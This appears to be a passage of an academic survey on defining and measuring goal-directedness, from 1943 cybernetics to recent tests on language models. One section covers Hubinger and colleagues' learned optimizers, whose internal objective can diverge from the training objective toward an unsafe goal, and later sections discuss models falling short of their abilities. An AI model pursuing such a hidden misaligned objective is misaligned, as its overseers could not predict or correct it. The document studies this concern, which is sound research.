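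In their history of AI in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook since 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with tracing purposive behavior to a mechanism that tries to reduce the difference between the current state and the goal state. This is accurate for what the 1943 paper called teleological behavior, but not for its wider class of purposeful behavior. Russell and Norvig also present the three as challenging behaviorist orthodoxy, which is half right, because the three brought purpose back but called their own method behavioristic. Russell and Norvig add that modern control theory, which designs systems to do as well as possible on an objective over time, roughly matches their own view of AI.

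The connection with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, is less direct. The field took much of its mathematics from Bellman and its idea of trial and error from the psychology of animal learning. After discussing the 1943 paper, Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, call reinforcement learning "goal-driven (and therefore teleological)". By the paper's narrow definition, though, a goal isn't enough to make behavior teleological, and a reward is not an error signal. A reward of 3 doesn't indicate whether the program went too far or not far enough. Reinforcement learning is more like the slow second loop of Ashby's homeostat, which changed the machine's connections when its behavior was going badly.

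### Measures of intelligence and optimization

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this reward-based picture to define intelligence in 2007. They described it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

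Like the 1943 definition, this one is behavioral, because only the agent's actions and their rewards matter. It also resembles Braithwaite's plasticity, with a weight for each set of circumstances. But the environment supplies the goal, so the formula measures how well an agent can pursue goals it is given, not whether it has one of its own. Nobody can calculate the formula's value exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language, which can greatly change how agents compare.

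Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scored outcomes instead of agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision-making, started from two things, a ranking of outcomes by preference and a measure of how many outcomes are possible. The score of an outcome is

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A result in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight, counting itself, are at least as good.

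A high score is not always evidence that something was steering, as a reader's comment on the essay shows. If every optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries. Another reader complained that the measure leaves out the number of attempts, so a lucky guess and a long search get the same score if they reach the same outcome.

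The measure also requires a ranking of outcomes, and Yudkowsky asked how we could know that a random-looking run of coin flips wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. He answered that we should infer a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Inferring a goal helps when we can't predict the steps but can still predict the result, as when we expect a chess master to win without knowing the moves.

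### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) shifts the focus from outcomes to behavior under disturbance. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the "basin of attraction", and that keeps this tendency when perturbed. Its first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

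These are Nagel's plasticity and persistence, without his condition that the variables be independent. Flint therefore accepts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one, since a barrier can stop the ball halfway. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

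Flint also distinguishes the robot from the ball by a property he calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a different target, such as the top of the valley, but generally no tiny change to the ball will do this. Retargetability seems to capture much of what Nagel wanted from his independence condition, since a furnace could be connected to any setting but the force on a marble can't. By this account, the torpedo with crossed wires is a system that someone has accidentally retargeted.

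Flint's definition excludes some of what people call optimization. A program could find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step, with no intermediate guess to disturb. It differs from the square-root program roughly as the snake's strike differs from the torpedo. The definition also applies to whole systems rather than their parts. A torpedo, a ship and the sea may together tend toward a collision, but this alone doesn't show that the torpedo was chasing the ship. Flint accepts this, and thinks the question of which part is "doing" the optimizing often has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

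### Optimizers that search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) broke completely with the behavioral tradition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They state directly that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its input-output behavior.

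They had a practical reason. People train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, by repeatedly changing the numbers to improve its score. The training process is an optimizer, but the network it produces need not be one. It may only have habits that scored well. If the network does search for good plans, its own objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and both objectives fit everything it has done so far. They lead to different behavior only when someone puts the program in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

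Their distinction between what a system is *for* and what it pursues resembles Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, though theirs rests on search and his on need. They also disagree with Flint about living things. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows toward full size even after someone cuts off its branches, whereas Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

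Defining an objective in terms of search handles both of the old counterexamples. A marble has no objective because it doesn't search, while a program searching for an impossible walk across Königsberg has one even though it must fail. But the definition also includes trivial cases that nobody would worry about, such as a line of code that returns the largest of ten numbers by searching the possible outputs for the one that scores highest. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for what concerns them, which is steady pressure toward a coherent and unsafe objective.

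### A bottle cap, a robot and a thermostat

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan tested such definitions with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle where it would rarely be by chance. If a bottle takes up a thousandth of a sealed box, the chance that ten molecules placed at random would all be inside it is 1 in 10³⁰, which is about 100 bits. The cap therefore scores very well if the preferred outcome is water in the bottle. Yudkowsky can reply that "a rigid lid" is a shorter description than any story about the cap's aims. Filan accepted the force of that reply and offered the human liver as a harder case. The liver is complicated, and a person couldn't earn money without it, but earning money isn't its goal.

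The second test comes from Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera around, fires a laser at anything whose blue value passes a threshold, and continues on its way. With ten blue objects, each either intact or destroyed, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, so a robot that destroys all ten has achieved 10 bits. An observer would probably conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. But when a gray projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the image every time and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that inverts colors, it doesn't resist and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander concluded that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

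In Miller, Galanter and Pribram's terms, the robot lacks the second test, because it fires and moves on without checking whether the blue has gone. A thermostat keeps sensing the room after the furnace lights, so there is a better case for saying that it has a goal than that the robot does, although the thermostat is the simpler device.

Wei Dai, a reader of Alexander's essay, imagined another robot that behaves the same way but runs a different program. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and chooses actions that leave as few blue cells as possible. Because it searches, it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Since the two robots behave alike in every situation, no definition based only on behavior can distinguish them.

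| Case | Yudkowsky: a preferred outcome that chance rarely produces | Flint: return to a small target set | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Many bits, but a simpler description is available | No, because spilled water stays out | No |
| Alexander's robot | 10 bits for ten objects | Yes, until it meets a hologram | No, it follows a fixed rule |
| Wei Dai's robot | The same | The same | Yes |
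| Thermostat | 5 bits, in the example below | Yes, within the furnace's limits | No, it compares two temperatures |

The thermostat's score assumes that, without a furnace, the room would be equally likely to have any temperature in a 32-degree range, and that the thermostat keeps it within the best one-degree band. That band is 1/32 of the range, so the score is 5 bits. Describing the thermostat as having a goal is also useful, because it lets us predict the room's temperature without knowing the weather. The thermostat's setting is explicit and easy to change, but the thermostat is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it never compares possible actions.

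An optimizing thermostat might instead simulate several heating schedules overnight and choose the cheapest one that warms the house by morning. On an ordinary night, it could light the furnace at the same moments as the simple thermostat. If the price of fuel fell at midnight and someone entered the new price, only the optimizing thermostat would change its schedule. So the internal difference can show in behavior, but only if someone thinks of a test that exposes it.

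### What a utility function adds to a goal

A goal state divides outcomes into success and everything else. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so it can represent a goal state by giving success a 1 and everything else a 0. It can also rank the failures. Russell and Norvig use the example of an automated taxi. Many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper, and the goal of arriving doesn't determine how much delay is worth accepting for extra safety.

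Utilities matter most when results are uncertain. Suppose a room at 20 degrees has a utility of 10, a room at 17 has 8 and a room at 5 has 0. An old furnace can safely hold the room at 17. Running it harder has an even chance of reaching 20 and an even chance of breaking the furnace, which would leave the room at 5. The expected utility of running it harder is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 8, so it is better to stay at 17. A system whose only goal was 20 degrees would run the furnace harder, because staying at 17 has no chance of reaching that goal.

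John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this way of choosing a foundation in 1944, a year after "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". They proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the gamble the person prefers. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. McCulloch reported that his rats' preferences formed a circle, which violates this condition. If he was right, no utility function describes them, though each of their drives could still work as a feedback loop.

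The single scale is also a weakness. Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy, pointed out that machine learning systems usually define goals by a utility, loss or reward function, which causes trouble when there are several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. A utility function also has no stopping point. A man hammering a nail stops when it is flush, but, as Flint notes, someone working to increase a bank balance has a target with no upper bound. Nor does a utility function contain anything like an error signal, since you can't tell from a room's utility of 8 whether it is too hot or too cold.

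### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

The most serious objection is that a utility function may only restate what a system does. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a history in which the system behaves exactly as it actually does, and 0 to any other history. Whatever the system does then has the highest possible utility. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about their "behavioral objective", the objective that a system's behavior appears to pursue. By this construction even a brick has a behavioral objective, and a bottle cap perfectly pursues the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that even a robot that only twitched would be maximizing some utility function.

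This is a modern form of the complaint, which Richard Taylor took from Mace, that an observer can choose any actual result as the goal. It matters because people sometimes argue that a capable AI system must maximize a utility function and will therefore pursue some goal relentlessly. If every possible system maximizes some utility function, nothing follows about how a particular one will behave.

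*Defining optimization* treats the objection as something to clarify, not as a serious threat to a definition. One way to clarify it is to limit what the utility may depend on. The trick needs a utility that refers to the system's own actions at every moment. If the utility may depend only on distance and effort, the hand with k = 1.5 maximizes no such utility, as the earlier calculation showed. The limit needs a justification, though, and someone who cares about style might have a good reason to value a particular series of movements for its own sake.

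Yudkowsky's requirement of a shorter description works without such a limit. "Behave like a bottle cap" can't be shorter than a description of how bottle caps behave, so it explains nothing. The same requirement counts against giving the blue-minimizing robot a longer goal to fit its behavior, such as reducing whatever its camera currently registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compared this to drawing a curve through every point on a graph, and such a curve predicts the next point poorly. A utility function has content if an observer fixes it in advance and it then predicts what the system does in new situations.

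That reply, like Dennett's account, makes a system's goal depend partly on which description is most useful to an observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Hubinger and colleagues avoid relying on an observer's description by asking which objective the system actually uses when it searches. This works only for systems that search, and only if someone can find the objective inside them.

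### The 1943 paper in recent work on agents

Researchers still cite the 1943 paper when they explain what an agent is, and they usually get the main idea right. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, credits cybernetics with separating goal-directed organization from conscious intention and from an outside designer. The 1943 paper's contrast between the torpedo and the clock supports the claim about designers. The claim about conscious intention needs qualifying, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow applied purpose to machines without minds but also based the concept on our awareness of voluntary activity. *A Matter of Time* also connects the 1943 paper with the return to an attractor without anticipation. The amoeba in the 1943 paper does pursue its source without anticipating, but return to an attractor is a wider class that includes the marble in the bowl.

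Ferreira writes that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow showed goal-directedness to be a "structural property", because a system can sense the gap between its current state and a target and act to reduce it. The description of feedback is fair, but "structural" is the wrong word, because they deliberately left structure out of their method. Ferreira is more convincing when he argues that feedback explains how a system keeps to an active target, but not which of several targets should be active or whether the system has permission to pursue it. His example is a personal assistant program that receives a critical warning from work, a health alert and a burst of family messages, and has to decide which are worth an interruption.

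Other papers misstate how the 1943 paper relates prediction to purpose. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on metabolism and physical organization instead of computation. They retell the cat's pursuit of the mouse correctly but treat prediction as part of purpose itself. In the 1943 paper, predictive behavior was only a subclass of purposeful behavior, and the amoeba was purposeful without it. Alicea and colleagues instead separate prediction from purpose, citing the paper for "non-purposeful prediction", a category its classification does not contain. They also write that positive feedback acts as a comparator while a system approaches its target, and that lack of progress produces negative feedback. This confuses "positive" and "negative" with success and failure.

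*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses cybernetics as an analogy for AI agents and presents classical results about feedback, stability and regulation as a foundation for designing agents built on large AI models. One of these results is that a sufficiently rich record of inputs and outputs from well-chosen tests can replace knowledge of a system's structure. This black-box method can predict what the two blue-shooting robots will do, but it can't reveal which of them is searching, because Wei Dai specified that they behave alike.

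## Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

If any behavior can be fitted by some utility function, a good fit doesn't show that a system has a goal. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have tried to determine by calculation or experiment whether a system has goals. Most of them start from Dennett's view that a system has goals if treating it as having them helps predict what it does. Most have worked with small grid worlds, in which a mouse looks for cheese or a triangle moves among balloons.

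### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. A *device* description lists the system's response to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. An observer who starts with no preference between the two can apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

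M_g is the probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals on the observer's list. M_d is the corresponding average for the device descriptions. The general version gives longer descriptions less weight, and so turns Yudkowsky's demand for a shorter description into a probability.

Newton's laws directly predict a falling stone's curved path, while the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. Attributing a goal is more useful for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. So the network counts as an agent here, though not as an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search. The thermostat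 is a borderline case because the rule for switching on the heat is about as short as the goal of keeping the room near its setting.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a walled grid containing four colored balloons. Their devices respond only to the square in front of the triangle and its last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different tables of responses. Each of their agents has one balloon as its goal and sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better description, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability.

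| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 percent) |

The triangle can move clumsily and still be classed as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard enough to reach that even a slow route there is unlikely by chance. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. The device description did better than any agent description with a single goal, but much worse than agent descriptions that allowed the goal to change.

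The calculation classified one triangle, which turned whenever it met a wall, as a device. The triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the calculation considered only four goals, all of them balloons. Powers's test is also limited to the goals that the experimenter proposes.

The verdict also depends on how the observer penalizes complexity. If computing time carries no penalty, a device description can contain a program that plans, so an agent description can never score better by more than a fixed margin. If computing time is penalized but the agent descriptions' planning is exempt, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing the agent descriptions too, for example by doubling the length that counts against each goal. This is reasonable, but nothing in the system's behavior determines the size of the penalty. In *Towards Measuring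 Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) also used Bayes' rule, with equal weights for the possible goals, but acknowledged that the earlier weighting "seems more elegant".

### Changing what an action does

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that if we judge a system only by what it actually does, we may mistake such a rock for an agent whose goal is to stop the water. They proposed that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

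In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 percent of the time. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice should now choose left in order to end up on the right.

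The same kind of experiment can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a mouse that cared about its position only as a way to get cheese should stop adjusting to the ice.

The test is stricter than the 1943 definition. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. The torpedo with crossed wires fails in the same way, because it keeps steering as before even though its rudder now takes it away from ships. Both systems respond to errors without changing the rule that determines their response. Ashby's homeostat made something like that change when he reversed one of its connections, and so did Powers's subjects when the computer changed how the handle moved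 the cursor. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their definition may elaborate the cybernetic one, in which behavior adapts to achieve an objective, but this depends on what has to adapt.

They argue that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A trained program usually stops changing, and then only the training process adapts, so the training process is the agent and the finished program in general is not. Wright similarly explained a fish's thrashing by what thrashing had done for earlier fish. A drawback of this approach is that whether a thing is an agent depends on how much of its history the observer includes. A person passes the test on her own, since someone can tell her that the heater now cools.

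### The mouse and the cheese, with numbers

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, not just whether it is. They also objected that the earlier procedure finds an agent only when the diagram of a situation includes separate variables for how the world works, though the same situation can be drawn without them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

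To calculate it, the observer needs a model of someone who pursues a goal more or less competently. The model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is its skill. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at high β it nearly always takes the best option, and at a negative β it prefers the worst. Among all policies that do equally well, this is the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the level of success. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

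MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(choice) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β(choice) is the probability the model gave to the choice the system made, n is the number of options, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the system's behavior.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1.

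1. The model moves toward the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). The best match is β = log 2, which gives 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.
2. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A coin toss gets log ½ = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese is perfectly predictable at very high β, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

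A mouse that always moves *away* also scores 0.69, because a very negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They add that one could put a minus sign on the score of anything that does worse than chance. The unsigned score suits the torpedo with crossed wires, which responds to ships as reliably as a correctly wired one.

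The score adds up over decisions, so a long task provides more evidence than a short one. A device that makes 100 two-way choices can score up to 69, but this doesn't make it 100 times more purposeful than the mouse. The score also falls as a goal gets easier. In an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the walker toward it, the best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square and 16.8 when it was three, because more policies reach a larger target by luck. At four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9. When the researchers instead had a neural network search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The walker always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behavior better.

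That search needs limits, because any system that always makes the same choices is perfectly goal-directed toward making them, which is the triviality of utility functions again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise scoring goals about the system's surroundings, not its own actions, and they note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. The score can also be misleadingly low if a relevant goal is left out. They warn that a goal can predict behavior well in the situations observed and fail in new ones, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help to separate true goals from spurious ones.

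### Ability and effort in language models

A system can fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model with what it could have done:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimeters on average, using its full abilities would give 18.5, and the model actually reaches 17.8. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its full abilities would allow, or 2.8 ÷ 3.5 = 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it uses its full abilities. Ehring's bird of prey, which always misses its aim, could also be fully goal-directed by this standard, although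 it was a counterexample to the earlier definitions.

It is difficult to find out what the model could have done, so the researchers broke each task into smaller ones. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the height. A single measurement of an 8-centimeter block is typically off by 0.8 centimeters, but the average of four is typically off by 0.4. The researchers therefore first asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a model that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. Other tasks required splitting the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, then building them while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work.

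They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks. Most did not use their full abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took far fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

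The models ranked in much the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. The order also roughly matched their ranking on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway and the model could give up or start again. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities.

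The models might have shown the same drop because they lost track of earlier information in a long conversation. The researchers checked this on the Gemini models by giving them the small tasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally still did better than on the combined task. The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one, which is harder to check. A model that made little effort on both would look fully goal-directed.

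The goal in these tests comes from the prompt, so they don't show what other goals a model may have. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may then be competently pursuing both the prompted goal and brevity, rather than making a weak effort at the prompted goal alone. Taylor complained in 1950 that the observer supplies the goal, and here the experimenters do so openly. Their measure can still mislead, because a model that scores low on the prompted goal could score high on the two goals together.

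### Mice without cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, both at the University of Copenhagen, challenge such measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with several examples involving mice. In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that wanders at random. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem of a missing goal. Rajcic and Søgaard call the measure too permissive because every behavior is optimal in this case. But both mice score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which means that their movements are no evidence of a goal. The error is the older one of overlooking a goal that is there, and an experimenter can often correct it by putting some cheese in the grid and watching again.

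In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. If the utility depends only on falling in, no choice affects it and the score is zero. That is the right result, and it would be hard to get from the 1943 definition. Taylor had complained that any condition in which an object ends up could count as its goal, and comparing the mouse with one that moves at random avoids this problem. A stone assigned a utility for reaching cheese also scores zero, because it cannot move. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined for the stone, because the stone's best and random results are the same and the formula divides zero by zero.

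A more serious problem is that the same behavior can fit goals of differing detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat now or to carry the cheese off. Scheffler's example of a cat, a mouse and a bowl of cream raised the same problem. The newer measures make some of these questions answerable. If there is a nut on the side without cheese, a mouse that always goes to the cheese still scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, but it now scores zero for wanting any food, since it would get food on either side. The observer has to think of using a nut, though, and goals can always be made more specific, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests settles them all. Still, the mouse's preference for cheese over nuts need not be only the observer's interpretation.

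Their last example has two mice in one grid. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each must reason about the other's reasoning. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Once the second mouse's habits are known, an observer can avoid this by treating that mouse as part of the surroundings, much as Wiener's predictor treated the pilot. The resulting score holds only until the second mouse changes its habits, which it has good reason to do when the two are competing.

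### A known goal and an unknown belief

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved a limit on predicting a system from its behavior that doesn't depend on odd cases. They assume that the system always does what it believes is best, and that it knows exactly what each of its actions does in the situations where the observer has watched it. They also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and can see how well it does. Even then, the observer may not be able to predict the system's choice in a new situation.

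Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, and wants as many good outcomes as possible. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of the five have good blood pressure anyway. The doctors have seen how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Now some patients start taking a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI may believe either of two accounts of how the body works:

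| Patients (of 5) with a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, under either account | 2 | 3 | B |
| With the second drug, first account | 1 | 4 | B |
| With the second drug, second account | 4 | 2 | A |

The two accounts match on everything the doctors have seen. Among the two kinds of patient who had good blood pressure all along, A works for one and B for both, so B leads by one. For the other three kinds, nobody has seen what happens once their blood pressure improves. They could all do better on B or all on A, so B's lead in the share of good outcomes is between (1 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.4 and (1 + 3) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Because that range includes zero, the doctors can't rule out either choice.

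An observer can still sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose four of the five kinds of patient had good blood pressure from the start and B led by two among them. B's overall lead would be at least (2 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.2, so an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. The general theorem gives exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Doing so tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the old data.

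The theorem is about beliefs and future choices and takes the goal as known. It still bears on goals, because an observer who doesn't know the goal is worse off. Suppose the AI prescribes A to patients on the second drug. If the doctors accept the first account, the AI seems to have stopped caring about outcomes, but if they accept the second, it is doing its best. In Ducasse's analysis of purposive acts, the same act can fit many pairs of desire and belief. The 1943 paper could ignore this problem because a torpedo has very little that could be called a belief.

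### The useless key

One response is to look for the beliefs inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and the model moved one square at a time. It could see the whole map, so it didn't have to explore or remember. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze, with 10 random grids for each combination and 10 runs on each grid.

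The researchers counted how many of the model's moves lay on a shortest path. The share fell from 97.3 percent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 percent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 percent on an open floor to 66.6 percent in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This last test is a modern check of plasticity, because a model that had only learned to drift toward the lower right corner, for example, would have failed it.

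They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. A third layout had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, slightly below the 75.5 percent it managed without a key.

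Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. An observer could instead say that the model has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. The runs are consistent with both explanations. A Kenton-style experiment might help, such as telling the model that it loses points for collecting the key and checking whether it learns to avoid it.

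For the internal evidence, the researchers used probes. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from them, in this case what occupies each square of the grid. The best probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe got only 39.1 percent on the 11-by-11 grids. The best probe's maps were blurred. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but missed much of the walls' detail. Arghal and colleagues call these maps "cognitive maps", a term Tolman introduced in 1948 for what a rat learns about a maze.

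The maps made it possible to ask whether a move that is wrong on the real grid would be right on the grid the model seems to have in its activations.

| Grid size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that are right on the real grid (%) | 97.3 | 95.2 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Moves that are right on the decoded map (%) | 90.1 | 88.2 | 77.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Mistakes that are right on the decoded map (%) | 48.3 | 42.4 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 60.1 |

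On average, the decoded maps accounted for about 58 percent of the mistakes. Someone who saw only the moves would have judged the model less goal-directed because of these mistakes, though it may have been heading for the goal as well as its map allowed. Richard Taylor wanted this distinction between what an agent desires and what it believes, and here the researchers tried to infer the belief from something other than the model's moves.

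Some of these explained mistakes must be coincidence, because a map that puts the goal a square or two away will make some wrong moves right even if the model didn't use it. The decoded map also predicts the model's moves overall less well than the real grid does, at every size. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but adding candidates makes any move more likely to be right for at least one of them.

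Probes also recovered something like a plan from the model's activations. They predicted its next move with 41.5 percent accuracy just before it began to reason in words and 66.5 percent just after, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But they predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the activations before reasoning (7.3 percent accuracy for five moves, against 0.1 percent for guessing). Their accuracy in decoding the map of the grid also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 percent. Reasoning apparently narrowed the model's activations toward the next step.

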